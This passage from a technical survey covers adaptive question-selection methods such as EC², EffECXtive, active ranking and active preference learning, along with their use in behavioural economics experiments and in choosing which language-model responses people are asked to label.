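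Even a single pass takes too long when any combination of 30 answers can be wrong, because each original hypothesis then has over a billion copies. For such cases, Golovin and colleagues developed EffECXtive, short for "efficient edge cutting approximate objective". It updates the posterior probabilities *p*ᵢ of only the original hypotheses, using Bayes' rule and allowing for errors. It then selects the question with the largest expected increase in Σ *p*ᵢ² per unit of cost.

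For example, suppose four theories are equally likely, so that Σ *p*ᵢ² is 0.25. Two of them predict "yes" to a question and two predict "no", with a 10% error rate. The answer changes the probabilities to 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05. The sum rises to 0.41, so the question scores 0.16. A question for which all four theories make the same prediction scores zero, however uncertain the answer is.

The sum Σ *p*ᵢ² is the probability that two independent draws from the posterior pick the same hypothesis. Its negative logarithm is the Rényi entropy of order 2, a measure of uncertainty from the same family as Shannon entropy. EffECXtive therefore resembles information gain but measures uncertainty differently, and any program that already selects questions by information gain can easily switch to it.

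EffECXtive is fast, but the guarantee for EC² doesn't carry over to it, so the case for using it depends on experiments. It rescales probabilities after each answer and scores questions only by their effect on the probabilities of the original hypotheses, which are the classes here. The proof about the clerk therefore applies to it too, and it would need about 512 questions to find the file number. Its score also lacks diminishing returns. With four equally likely hypotheses and no errors, the first even split raises Σ *p*ᵢ² by 0.25 and the second by 0.50.

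### Which theory of risky choice describes a person?

Golovin and colleagues tested EffECXtive on a question from economics. A person chooses between two lotteries, and the aim is to find out which of four theories best describes the choices:

- In expected value theory, people prefer the lottery with the higher average payoff.
- In prospect theory, losses count for more than equal gains, and people distort probabilities.
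- Mean-variance-skewness theory scores a lottery by its average, its spread and its lopsidedness.
- Under constant relative risk aversion, each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before.

Each lottery could pay −10, 0 or 10 dollars, with probabilities that differed between lotteries. Suppose lottery 1 loses 10 dollars with probability 0.3 and wins 10 with probability 0.5, while lottery 2 loses or wins 10 with probability 0.1 each. Expected value theory favours lottery 1, which pays 2 dollars on average, over lottery 2, which averages zero. Prospect theory, with the experiment's parameters, counts a loss 2.2 times as heavily as a gain and favours lottery 2.

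The simulated subjects made errors more often when two lotteries were closer in utility. In this example, a subject who follows expected value theory would choose lottery 1 about 88% of the time. One who follows prospect theory would choose lottery 2 only about 59% of the time.

In the first simulation, Golovin and colleagues drew 1,000 subjects with fixed parameters for each theory and compared how often six methods identified the right theory. EffECXtive was clearly the most accurate, followed by information gain and then random questions. GBS, value of information and uncertainty sampling all did significantly worse than random questions. Uncertainty sampling asks the question whose answer is hardest to predict, but an answer can be hard to predict because the subject is nearly indifferent between the lotteries, in which case it reveals little about the theory.

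The second simulation was more realistic because the parameters also varied from subject to subject, with three possible values for each. With 500 simulated subjects, EffECXtive and information gain both did significantly better than random questions, but EffECXtive lost the advantage it had in the first simulation, and information gain did marginally better. Golovin and colleagues suggest that the wider range of parameters can make theories hard to distinguish and violates some of EffECXtive's assumptions.

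They also asked 11 people 30 questions each, selected by EffECXtive, and paid each person according to one of their choices, picked at random. Expected value theory fitted seven people best, prospect theory two, and the other two theories one each. The paper describes the seven as "7 out of 10", although the counts add up to 11. Golovin and colleagues attribute expected value theory's large share to the subjects' strong quantitative skills, and say they would need a larger sample to judge between the theories.

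### Six theories and 57 people

Debajyoti Ray, one of the three authors, continued this work in a doctoral thesis, *Efficient Methods for Empirical Tests of Behavioural Economics Theories* (2015). Ray calls the approach BROAD, for Bayesian Rapid Optimal Adaptive Designs. The new experiment added a second version of both prospect theory (cumulative) and mean-variance-skewness theory (normalized). Each lottery had one loss of $5, $10 or $20, a gain of $5, and a larger gain of $10, $20 or $50, which allowed 31,626 different pairs of lotteries.

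In simulations, EC² identified the right theory noticeably more often than information gain at error rates of 5% and 10%, and about equally often at 20%. GBS and value of information again did worse than random questions. Even asking all 31,626 questions identified the right theory only 88% to 91% of the time.

Ray then asked 57 people 30 questions each. The table compares the theories that best fitted them with the method's accuracy on simulated subjects after 50 questions.

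| Theory | Simulated subjects identified correctly | Most frequent mistake | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 96% | mean-variance-skewness, 3% | 17 |
| Prospect theory | 73% | cumulative version, 22% | 14 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 57% | original version, 41% | 11 |
| Mean-variance-skewness | 53% | expected value, 40% | 9 |
| Normalized mean-variance-skewness | 96% | none above 2% | 6 |
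| Constant relative risk aversion | 100% | none | 0 |

Ray concludes that prospect theory describes most subjects. Its two versions together account for 25 of the 57 people (44%), the largest group but not a majority. *Bayesian Rapid Optimal Adaptive Design (BROAD)* (2020), a working paper on the experiment, makes a more cautious claim in its abstract, which is that most people fall under either expected value theory or one of the two versions of prospect theory. Those groups together have 42 people. The abstract also calls the classification reliable, which is reasonable for the broad families but not for the two versions of prospect theory, since the method often confused them even after 50 questions. Some of the 17 people in the expected value group may also belong under mean-variance-skewness theory, because the two theories predict almost the same choices when a person cares little about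 spread.

The absence of constant relative risk aversion is more informative, because the method recognised every simulated subject of this type. Economists use this theory widely, but often in experiments without losses or very small probabilities. Ray suggests that people who seem to follow it in such experiments may instead follow prospect theory, which makes similar predictions for those lotteries.

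Speed also mattered because each person had to wait while the computer chose the next question. Scoring all 31,626 pairs by information gain took 20 seconds per question. With lazy evaluation, EC² took 0.4 seconds on average and never more than about six. Lazy evaluation isn't exact for EffECXtive, because its score for a question can rise as answers come in.

### Could people manipulate the questions?

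When questions adapt to earlier answers, a person who expects to be paid for one of their choices could give misleading answers early on to get better lotteries later. A fixed questionnaire doesn't have this problem. Ray calculated that in a version with ten questions, someone who follows expected value theory and knows in advance how the program will respond to all 1,024 possible sequences of choices could raise their expected earnings by only 8%.

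In the experiment, 30 of the 57 people learned that the questions would adapt to their answers and that they were free to exploit this. They earned $9.00 on average, compared with $9.44 for the other 27. Most said they hadn't tried to manipulate the program, and those who had tried found no effective way. The distribution of theories didn't differ significantly between the groups, although more people in the informed group appeared to follow expected value theory. The result makes widespread manipulation unlikely, but groups this small can only reveal large differences, so a small effect is still possible.

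### Money now or money later

Ray used the same method to study how people value delayed payments. Under exponential discounting, each extra day of waiting reduces a payment's value by the same percentage. Under hyperbolic discounting, this percentage shrinks as the delay grows. Two other models add a special preference for immediate payment, and a fifth, generalized hyperbolic discounting, includes the first two as special cases. Forty people each answered 50 questions, such as whether they preferred 45 dollars now or 50 dollars in two days.

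The generalized hyperbolic model fitted 20 people best, the exponential model 11, the two models with a preference for immediate payment seven together, and the simple hyperbolic model two. But 13 of the 40 people always chose the larger amount, however long the delay. Their answers give almost no information about how discounting changes over time, yet the method assigned them to the generalized hyperbolic model. Ray repeated the analysis with parameters that allow for such extreme patience and got much the same result. The weak support for a preference for immediate payment may also reflect the design, because even immediate payments came as gift cards or on debit cards.

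*Estimating Time Preferences from Budget Set Choices Using Optimal Adaptive Design* (Imai and Camerer, 2016) used EC² mainly to measure how patient each person is. In its online experiments, people divided a sum of money between an earlier and a later date, at an exchange rate that changed from question to question. After each of 20 questions, the program updated the probability of every model and parameter value and used EC² to choose the next rate and dates.

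Many people in such experiments put all the money on one date. The answer then shows only that the rate was too high or too low for that person to divide the sum, so the next question should change the rate enough to reverse the choice. The program made such changes, and people often switched from one date to the other. The estimates were close to those in earlier studies and much more precise than those from standard designs with the same number of questions. The gain in precision was largest around the middle of the experiment, which is useful for surveys that people may abandon halfway.

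Imai and Camerer criticise an unpublished 2012 version of BROAD for its unclear display, for not comparing its questions with other sequences in experiments, and for reporting no parameter estimates. Ray's thesis does report estimates, for example that people in the original prospect theory group weighted losses about 2.2 times as heavily as gains. But Ray warns that the program chose its questions to separate theories, which doesn't make them good for measuring parameters. Imai and Camerer describe their own sequences of questions as provably optimal, although the theorem for EC² only guarantees that they are within a logarithmic factor of optimal. Their evidence for greater precision comes from the experiment and from simulations with known parameters.

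## How many comparisons it takes to learn a ranking or a utility function, from 2011

Ray's lottery questions had to distinguish only six theories. To learn how a person ranks *n* items, a program has to distinguish *n*! possible orders, a number with 158 digits when there are 100 items. In the worst case, each answer to "Do you prefer this one to that one?" at best halves the number of remaining orders, so every method needs at least log₂ *n*! comparisons. This bound grows like *n* log₂ *n* and is 525 for 100 items.

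Ordinary sorting gets close to this minimum. Binary insertion adds the items to a list one at a time and finds each new item's place by binary search. For 100 items, it needs at most 573 of the 4,950 possible comparisons. Few people would answer 573 questions, so researchers have looked for assumptions that rule out most orders in advance.

### Items on a map

In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, Jamieson and Nowak (2011) assume that each item has a known position in *d*-dimensional space, and that a person ranks the items by their distance from an unknown ideal point. Comparing two items shows which is closer to the ideal point, and therefore on which side of the boundary halfway between them the ideal point lies. This boundary is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in higher dimensions.

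Suppose four cafés stand 1, 2, 4 and 8 km along a road, and a person prefers whichever is closer to home. The six pairs of cafés have midpoints at 1.5, 2.5, 3, 4.5, 5 and 6 km. These midpoints divide the road into seven stretches, and everyone who lives on the same stretch ranks the cafés in the same order. So only seven of the 24 orders are possible.

In general, the number of possible orders *Q*(*n*, *d*) satisfies

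*Q*(*n*, *d*) = *Q*(*n* − 1, *d*) + (*n* − 1) *Q*(*n* − 1, *d* − 1),

because a new item brings *n* − 1 new boundaries, and each one cuts *Q*(*n* − 1, *d* − 1) more regions in two. For a fixed *d*, the result grows like *n* to the power 2*d*, so its logarithm grows like 2*d* log₂ *n*. The table shows the effect for 100 items.

| Dimensions | Possible orders | Minimum number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
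| 1 | 4,951 | 13 |
| 2 | 12 million | 24 |
| 3 | 19 billion | 35 |
| 99 or more | 100! | 525 |

### Skipping implied answers

Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm takes the items in random order and compares each new item with all the earlier ones, skipping any comparison whose answer follows from the answers so far. Suppose a person lives at 4.7 km and the algorithm starts with the cafés at 2 and 4 km. The person prefers the one at 4 km, so the home lies beyond 3 km. The next café, at 1 km, requires no questions because anyone who lives beyond 3 km prefers both of the others to it. For the café at 8 km, the algorithm asks about the pair 2 and 8. The answer shows that the home lies before 5 km, so the algorithm can skip the pair 4 and 8. It still has to ask about 1 and 8, and this third question completes the order of all four cafés.

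With more dimensions, the algorithm checks whether the boundary between two items crosses the region where the ideal point can still lie. Once it has ranked *k* items, this region is usually small, and a new boundary crosses it with probability of order *d*/*k*². The algorithm checks the next item against each of these *k* items, so it needs about *d*/*k* questions on average to place it. Adding this over all items gives a total of order *d* log *n*, which matches the counting bound up to a constant.

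This average assumes that all possible orders are equally likely, or at least that none is much more likely than the rest. In the worst case, the algorithm can need far more questions. Even in two dimensions, some arrangements of items contain a region with *n* − 1 sides. Each side separates that region's order from another that differs in a single comparison, so confirming the order takes at least *n* − 1 questions.

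Random comparisons do much worse even on average. To settle the order, the sample must include every comparison whose boundary forms a side of the region, and each region has at least *d* sides. For 100 items in two dimensions, a random sample must contain about 3,500 of the 4,950 comparisons to have a 50% chance of including two particular ones. In ten dimensions, it must contain 93% of them to have the same chance of including ten particular ones. Jamieson and Nowak simulated their own method with 100 random items in up to 100 dimensions, and it never used more than twice the minimum number of questions.

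### Wrong answers

If errors are independent each time a question is asked, the algorithm can repeat the question and take a majority vote. With 100 items and a 10% error rate, Jamieson and Nowak's theorem requires asking every question 30 times for a 90% chance that the whole ranking is correct.

Much less repetition can be enough. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, found the exact cost of sorting a long list without a map when each answer is wrong with the same probability *p*. It is *n* log₂ *n* multiplied by

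1/*I*(*p*) + 1/[(1 − 2*p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/*p*)],

where *I*(*p*) = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) is the information in one answer, in bits. The multiplier is about 2.3 for an error rate of 10% and 43 for a rate of 40%.

When errors are persistent, repeating a question and taking the majority answer doesn't help. Persistent errors also make it impossible to recover the exact order reliably, because two orders may differ in a single comparison, and the person may always get that one wrong. Jamieson and Nowak therefore use comparisons with other items as votes. To decide between A and B, their method picks items that may lie between them in the order. For each such item C, if the person prefers A to C and C to B, that counts as a vote for A. If both answers are reversed, it counts as a vote for B. Otherwise C is ignored. When too few items might lie between A and B, the method leaves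 the item it was trying to add out of the ranking.

The guarantee for this method is weak for short lists. With 100 items and a 10% error rate, a 90% chance of success requires 67 voters per decision, and the theorem then guarantees a correct ranking of less than one item. The method did better in an experiment with 15 voters. People had judged the similarity of 100 sound recordings, and Jamieson and Nowak used each recording in turn as the ideal point. On a two-dimensional map, the method used 14.5% of the comparisons and ordered 31% of the pairs differently from the human judgments. The map itself disagreed with 23% of the judgments, so the method's error rate was only eight percentage points higher. A third dimension lowered the map's error rate only to 21%, and some of the human judgments may have been wrong. But 14.5% is about 700 comparisons, which is more than sorting needs when every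 answer is correct. The map was also made from the complete set of similarity judgments, and a questioner without such a map would first have to build one.

### Close items and the Bradley-Terry model

People make more mistakes when two items are almost equally good. The Bradley-Terry model of 1952 describes this by giving each item *i* a strength *w*ᵢ. The probability that *i* wins a comparison with *j* is

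1/(1 + exp(−(*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ))).

Equal items each win half the time. The older Thurstone model is similar but uses the normal distribution in place of this logistic curve.

If the better item wins with probability *q*, a majority vote over ln(1/δ)/[2(*q* − ½)²] independent repetitions picks it with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% certainty, this gives:

| Difference in strength | Better item wins | Repetitions |
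|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 11 |
| 1 | 73% | 29 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 2,400 |
| 0.01 | 50.25% | 240,000 |

Halving a small difference quadruples the cost, so a few near-ties can use up most of the questions.

### Does assuming a model save questions?

*Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) proved that assuming the Bradley-Terry model usually doesn't save many comparisons, even though for 100 items the model replaces 4,950 separate probabilities with 100 strengths.

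Their own method makes no assumption about how the probabilities relate. It ranks items by score, the probability that an item beats a randomly chosen opponent. In each round, the method compares every item not yet placed with a random opponent, then updates the item's share of wins and margin of error. To find the best ten items, for example, it stops testing an item once the margins show that it is clearly inside or outside the top ten.

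The number of comparisons needed is the sum of 1/gap² over all items, up to logarithmic factors, where an item's gap is the distance from its score to the nearest score on the other side of the cut-off. A method that picks pairs at random in advance must test every item as thoroughly as those closest to the cut-off, so it needs about *n*/(smallest gap)². If 100 items have evenly spaced scores, finding the top ten with random pairs takes about 31 times as many comparisons, ignoring logarithms. The two formulas agree for ranking all 100 items, because each item is equally close to its nearest neighbour.

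The sum of 1/gap² is also, up to a constant, a lower limit on the comparisons needed by any method that must work whenever the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. Knowing that the model holds can therefore reduce the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor. The constant is 0.164 if every winning probability lies between 3/8 and 5/8, and 0.07 if they range from 1/4 to 3/4. It shrinks further as the probabilities approach 0 or 1, and knowing the model can then help a great deal. When the stronger item always wins, sorting methods find the best item in order *n* log *n* comparisons, while Heckel and colleagues' method needs order *n*² log *n*.

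In simulations with ten items, Heckel and colleagues' method did as well as or better than two methods designed for such models, unless some probabilities were close to 0 or 1. When they replaced some of the Bradley-Terry probabilities with random numbers, the other two methods often picked the wrong item, while theirs stayed reliable. Their method can be too cautious, however. *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) compares it with counting wins in random pairs, on two datasets and with between 8 and 256 comparisons. The method left many pairs unresolved, and its estimates were barely more accurate than those from counting wins.

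The result is consistent with the *d* log *n* bound. Jamieson and Nowak assume that each item's position is known, so comparing two items also gives information about others. In the Bradley-Terry model, every item has its own unknown strength, so learning that one item is strong reveals nothing about an item that nobody has compared yet.

### Utility as a weighted sum

Known features help in the same way as a map. A linear utility function scores an item by multiplying each feature by how much the person cares about it, then adding the results. Suppose flat A scores 0.9 for light and 0.3 for quiet, and flat B scores 0.5 and 0.6. A person who gives light a weight of *w* and quiet a weight of 1 − *w* prefers A if 0.4*w* > 0.3(1 − *w*), which means *w* > 3/7.

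With *m* features, each comparison cuts the space of possible weights along a flat boundary through the origin, and the answer determines which side to keep. After several answers, the remaining weights, called the version space, form a region with flat sides. Greedy methods either try to cut this region as evenly as possible or choose questions by information gain, as Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017) do in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*.

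If the questioner can invent any pair of items and the answers are error-free, a simple method is enough. It finds the most important feature with *m* − 1 comparisons, then uses binary search to find every other weight as a fraction of the largest, asking, for example, whether the person would give up half a unit of the most important feature for a full unit of another. For ten features and fractions accurate to within an interval of 0.01, this takes 9 + 9 × 7 = 72 comparisons. Counting the distinguishable combinations shows that no method can guarantee this accuracy with fewer than 60. The number of comparisons grows in proportion to *m* log(1/ε), where ε is the accuracy, so halving ε adds only one comparison per unknown weight.

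Learning is much harder when the pairs arrive at random. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) shows that with error-free answers, about (*m* + log(1/δ))/ε random pairs are enough to predict all but a fraction ε of future answers, with probability 1 − δ. Halving ε therefore doubles the number of pairs. The weights may remain unknown however many pairs arrive. For example, if every pair of flats has its boundary at *w* = 0.1 or *w* = 0.9, a person with *w* = 0.2 and one with *w* = 0.8 give identical answers.

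Noise makes prediction harder too. Under Bradley-Terry, the answer to a near-tie is almost random, and if most pairs are near-ties, the number of answers needed can grow exponentially in 1/ε. Ge and colleagues avoid this by assuming that near-ties are rare and that the pairs are reasonably spread out. They also prove that a questioner who can choose the pairs learns the weights efficiently, with or without noise. Their measure of prediction error treats a mistake on a near-tie like any other, even though choosing the slightly worse of two flats leaves a person only slightly worse off.

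### G-optimal and D-optimal designs

In practice, a questioner often has to choose from a fixed list of pairs. *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) studies this problem for pairs of language model responses, where each human label costs money. A vector *z* describes how the features of the two responses differ, and θ is the unknown weight vector. The score *z*·θ is positive if people tend to prefer the first response, and its size determines how often they prefer it, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The goal is to get the sign of the score right for every pair on the list.

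Many earlier methods use criteria from the statistics of experimental design. The two common ones start from the information matrix *M*, the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)*zz*ᵀ over all labels, where *z* represents the labelled pair and *p* is the probability that the label favours the first response. The variance of the estimated score of any pair *z* is approximately *z*ᵀ*M*⁻¹*z*.

- A G-optimal design minimises the largest of these variances over all pairs.
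- A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of *M*, which minimises the volume of the region of plausible weight vectors.

*Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists several methods for language models that use D-optimality, some of which fix the comparisons in advance while others choose them greedily. If the factors *p*(1 − *p*) are treated as constants, the logarithm of the determinant has diminishing returns, so greedy selection has the classical 63% guarantee for the increase in this quantity. That guarantee is about overall uncertainty and does not ensure that the signs are known.

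The following three pairs show the difference.

| Pair | Estimated score | Margin of error | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.15 |

Selecting the pair with the widest range gives pair 1, although the sign of its score is already clear. Uncertainty sampling selects the pair whose estimated score is closest to zero, which is pair 3, where there is little left to learn. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule subtracts the absolute value of the estimated score from the margin of error and selects the pair with the largest result. The results for pairs 1, 2 and 3 are −0.5, 0.4 and 0.05, so it selects pair 2.

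### A bound that depends on the near-ties

Zhao and Jun also developed a more elaborate method with a proven bound on the number of labels. Suppose a fraction λ of the labels goes to each pair, and let *H*(λ) be the average information per label. After *t* labels, the standard error of a pair's score is about √(*z*ᵀ*H*(λ)⁻¹*z*/*t*). The sign is clear once this is well below |*z*·θ|, so the main quantity in the bound is

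ρ\* = min over λ of the largest *z*ᵀ*H*(λ)⁻¹*z* / (*z*·θ)².

Without the denominator, this would be a G-optimal design. Suppose there are 100 pairs, each depending on a different feature. Ninety-nine have a score of 1 and the last has a score of 0.1. The best allocation gives 44% of the labels to the near-tie, and ρ\* is about 900. A G-optimal design spreads the labels almost evenly, which raises the same ratio to about 51,000. For *d* such pairs and a near-tie with score ε, Zhao and Jun prove that the greedy rule needs on the order of *d* + 1/ε² labels, while selection by the widest range needs on the order of *d*/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. They give no bound for the greedy rule beyond this example.

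The best allocation depends on θ, which the questioner doesn't know, so the method with the general bound works in rounds. It starts with a G-optimal warm-up to estimate θ roughly. In each round it calculates the best allocation for the pairs whose sign is still unclear, collects the labels, drops the pairs it has settled, and halves the score it aims to detect. At the end it asks all the questions from these rounds again and fits the final model to the new answers alone. This repetition is necessary because the margin-of-error formula is valid only if earlier answers did not influence the choice of questions.

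The total is at most a constant times ρ\*, multiplied by logarithmic factors, plus terms that don't depend on how close the near-ties are. Zhao and Jun also prove that any method needs at least about 3.3ρ\* labels on average, or 3,000 in the example, if all scores lie between −1 and 1 and the method may fail with probability 5%. The method is therefore close to optimal when near-ties account for most of the labels. But the additional terms can be enormous. For 100 pairs with 15 features and a 5% chance of failure, the formula for the warm-up alone gives more than six million labels.

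Zhao and Jun describe their result as the first for this problem that adapts to the difficulty of the particular list. An earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, gives a bound of order *d*²/Δ² queries, where Δ is the gap between the best response and the others. That bound also depends on the instance, but it applies to choosing good responses, not to getting the sign right for every pair.

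### Tests of the greedy rule

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's dataset of human judgments about helpful and harmless responses. They converted the text into features with a fixed language model and trained only the weights on those features, selecting pairs in batches of 50. On average over 50 runs, the greedy rule predicted held-out judgments more accurately than random selection and four other methods. D-optimal selection did well early and then improved slowly, while uncertainty sampling started slowly but nearly caught up. The greedy rule also led throughout on a second dataset, but on a third its advantage over uncertainty sampling disappeared in the later stages.

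They also used the trained weights to choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new requests. Two other AI models judged the choices. The results favoured the greedy rule over all five alternatives at all three labeling budgets, though some of the confidence intervals included zero. Its advantage over D-optimal selection was among the smaller ones.

The theory assumes that errors are drawn anew each time a pair is queried. In these datasets, each pair has one fixed label, so asking about a near-tie again would return the same answer. Only other pairs with similar features could correct a wrong label in the experiments.

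To test the method that works in rounds, Zhao and Jun generated 100 artificial pairs with 15 features. Sixty were easy, with scores between 0.61 and 1 in size, and 40 were hard, with scores between 0.045 and 0.09. At a score of 0.045, people prefer the better response only 51.1% of the time, and a majority vote on that pair alone would need about 12,000 labels to reach 95% certainty. A sign counted as settled when the estimated score exceeded its estimated margin of error, though it could still be wrong. A practical version of the method, with a warm-up of 75 labels instead of millions, settled more signs than any of the five alternatives after both 10,048 and 20,000 labels. Uncertainty sampling did by far the worst. It spent most of its labels on the hard pairs, which share a direction, and learned too little about the other directions to settle many of the easy ones.

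### When people disagree

All these methods look for a single ranking or weight vector. If preferences differ between people, the option that wins most comparisons can have the lower average utility. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and 60% of users prefer A to B by 0.4 while the other 40% prefer B by 0.9. B's average utility is then higher by 0.12. If the Bradley-Terry strengths are five times the utilities, the first group chooses A 88% of the time and the second group 1% of the time, so A wins 53% of all comparisons. Asking more users one question each would only make the estimate of that 53% more precise.

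In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) calculate how many times each user must repeat the same comparison, with a fresh error each time, before one can rank options by average utility. If Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between two options, on the order of log(1/Δ) repetitions per user are necessary and sufficient in the worst case.

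The obvious method needs far more comparisons. It estimates each user's utility difference from how often one item beats the other, caps the estimate at the largest possible value, and averages over users. For a user whose true difference is at the cap, errors can only lower the estimate, so the average is too low no matter how many users there are. Removing this bias takes on the order of 1/Δ² repetitions per user.

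One of Aiyer and Shao's remedies is a different formula for estimating the difference in strength between two options. If a user chooses A in *W* out of *r* comparisons, the usual estimate is proportional to ln(*W*/(*r* − *W*)), which is infinite if A always wins. They replace the logarithm with *H*(*W*) − *H*(*r* − *W*), where *H*(*k*) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k* and *H*(0) = 0. Four wins out of five then give 1.08 instead of 1.39, and five out of five give 2.28. The average of the new estimate equals the first *r* terms of an infinite series for the true difference, and the missing terms shrink exponentially as *r* grows. If the true difference is 1, the estimate averages 0.93 with five repetitions and 0.99 with ten.

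Another of their methods varies the number of repetitions at random. Most users answer only a few questions, though a few must answer many, and the average per user stays constant however small Δ is. Aiyer and Shao point out that even modest repetition can be hard to obtain. For example, in January 2024 the website LM Arena, where visitors compare language models' responses, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

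## Overlapping decisions and random errors, 2013 to 2016

Equivalence-class edge cutting (EC²) assumes that each hypothesis calls for exactly one decision, and that asking every question would reveal it. Often neither is true. Two treatments may work equally well for the same illness, and random errors can leave a doctor in doubt even after every available test.

### When several decisions are good enough

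A robot can press a button on a microwave oven without knowing exactly where the oven is, because each push works for a range of positions. The ranges of neighbouring pushes overlap. *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (Javdani, Chen and colleagues, 2014) defines a decision region as the set of hypotheses for which a given decision succeeds. Questioning can stop as soon as one region contains the whole version space.

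EC² requires regions that don't overlap. Assigning each position to just one of the pushes that work for it would remove the overlap, but EC² would then use unnecessary questions to separate positions that the same push could handle.

Drawing edges only between hypotheses that share no decision doesn't work either. Suppose the button can be in position 1, 2 or 3. Push A works for positions 1 and 2, push B for 2 and 3, and push C for 1 and 3. Every two positions share a push, so there would be no edges and questioning would stop at once, even though no push works for all three positions.

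Javdani and colleagues propose a solution, hyperedge cutting, that links hypotheses in groups of *k* instead of pairs. It first merges hypotheses that have exactly the same suitable decisions. It then draws a hyperedge around every group of *k* merged hypotheses that no single region contains. A group may include the same member more than once, so two hypotheses with no decision in common still get a hyperedge when *k* is 3. As in EC², a hyperedge's weight is the product of its members' probabilities, and an answer cuts the hyperedge by ruling out any member.

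*k* need only be one more than the largest number of decisions that suit any one hypothesis. In the example, *k* is 3, and the only hyperedge links all three positions. Any answer that rules out a position cuts that hyperedge and shows which push to use.

Javdani and colleagues prove that the version space lies within one region exactly when no hyperedges remain, and that the weight of the hyperedges cut is adaptive submodular. Their approximation factor is *k* ln(1/*p*ₘᵢₙ) + 1, which equals the published factor for EC² when *k* = 2. This bound relies on the same general theorem, whose original proof was faulty.

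### Tests with a robot and with films

In simulations of the robot, the questions were 150 finger movements, each continuing until the finger touched something. Each contact ruled out the positions that couldn't have produced it. There were 2,000 possible positions and 50 possible pushes, and some positions suited as many as six pushes, so *k* was 7. The formula gives a factor of about 54, but over 1,000 trials the robot usually needed only two or three movements.

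Hyperedge cutting needed clearly fewer movements than generalized binary search (GBS) or EC², but did no better than value of information. Javdani and colleagues suggest that value of information did well because the task was so short, and expect it to fall behind on longer ones.

A second experiment supports this. The program had to find a category of films that suited a simulated user by asking which of two films was closer to the user's target. The experiment used 1,682 films, placed on a ten-dimensional map according to 943 people's ratings. Each film belonged to its two or four nearest categories. The table shows the average number of questions when every method could stop as soon as one category contained all the remaining films.

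| Method | 8 categories, 2 per film | 12 categories, 4 per film |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperedge cutting | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| EC² | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| GBS | 8.5 | 7.4 |
| Value of information | 10.3 | 8.8 |

The drawback is computing time, which can grow exponentially with *k*. With 12 categories, hyperedge cutting ran in 0.03 seconds when each film belonged to one category, but took up to two minutes when each belonged to four.

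### Several EC² problems at once

In *Submodular Surrogates for Value of Information*, Chen, Javdani and colleagues (2015) developed a faster method, DiRECt (decision region edge cutting), which needs no hyperedges. It sets up a separate EC² problem for each decision. In each problem, one class is the decision's region, and each of the other classes groups remaining hypotheses that have exactly the same suitable decisions. Cutting all the edges in any one of these problems is enough to identify a suitable decision.

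If *f*ᵢ is the fraction of the edge weight cut in problem *i*, the method greedily maximises

1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)…(1 − *f*ₘ),

where *m* is the number of decisions. This reaches 1 exactly when at least one problem is finished. For ordinary set functions, combining submodular objectives in this way gives another submodular objective. The same isn't true in general of adaptive submodular objectives, so the method needed its own proof, which uses the form of the EC² gain.

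DiRECt's approximation factor is 2*m* ln(1/*p*ₘᵢₙ) + 1, which follows from the same general theorem. This guarantee is weak for many decisions, but regions that don't overlap can share one EC² problem. If 25 pushes are in a row and each region overlaps only its neighbours, the odd-numbered pushes can share one problem and the even-numbered pushes another, which reduces the number in front of the logarithm from 50 to 4. The corresponding number for hyperedge cutting is 3, so its guarantee is slightly better, but DiRECt's computing time grows only in proportion to the number of problems and the number of hypotheses.

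With five categories per film, hyperedge cutting failed to choose a single question within an hour. DiRECt remained fast and needed fewer questions than every method except hyperedge cutting. It also handled a version of the robot task with 20,000 positions, which was too large for hyperedge cutting, but value of information again did about as well.

Overlap can also come from accepting slightly inferior decisions. Chen, Javdani and colleagues count a decision as good enough if its expected utility, given the answers to all the questions, would be within ε of the best. They applied this to a conservation problem in which experts had listed eight possible reasons why a population of whooping cranes failed to reproduce, and seven ways to respond. Allowing for at most one wrong answer turned the eight hypotheses into 37 noisy copies. DiRECt and hyperedge cutting needed about the same number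 of questions, and significantly fewer than value of information.

### Why random errors rule out certainty

The crane example limits the number of errors, so enough answers can still eliminate a hypothesis. If each answer can independently be wrong, any sequence of answers is possible under any hypothesis. Suppose two illnesses are equally likely, they imply opposite answers to every question, and each answer is wrong with probability 0.1. Each answer in favour of the first illness multiplies its odds by 9. After five such answers the odds are 59,049 to 1, but no number of answers can rule out the second illness completely.

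If errors are drawn afresh each time a question is asked, repeating questions can make the remaining doubt as small as desired, so *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems* treats this case as covered by its error-free analysis. If errors are persistent, repeating a question only returns the same answer, and the questioner may run out of different questions.

A more realistic goal is to ask questions until the probability of a wrong conclusion is below a permitted level δ. Chen, Hassani and Krause adopted this goal in 2016. In their model, errors are persistent but independent between questions.

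Value of information, here the policy of choosing the question that most reduces this probability, can again do arbitrarily badly. EC² must also change, because random errors prevent it from cutting any edges.

### Discounting edges instead of cutting them

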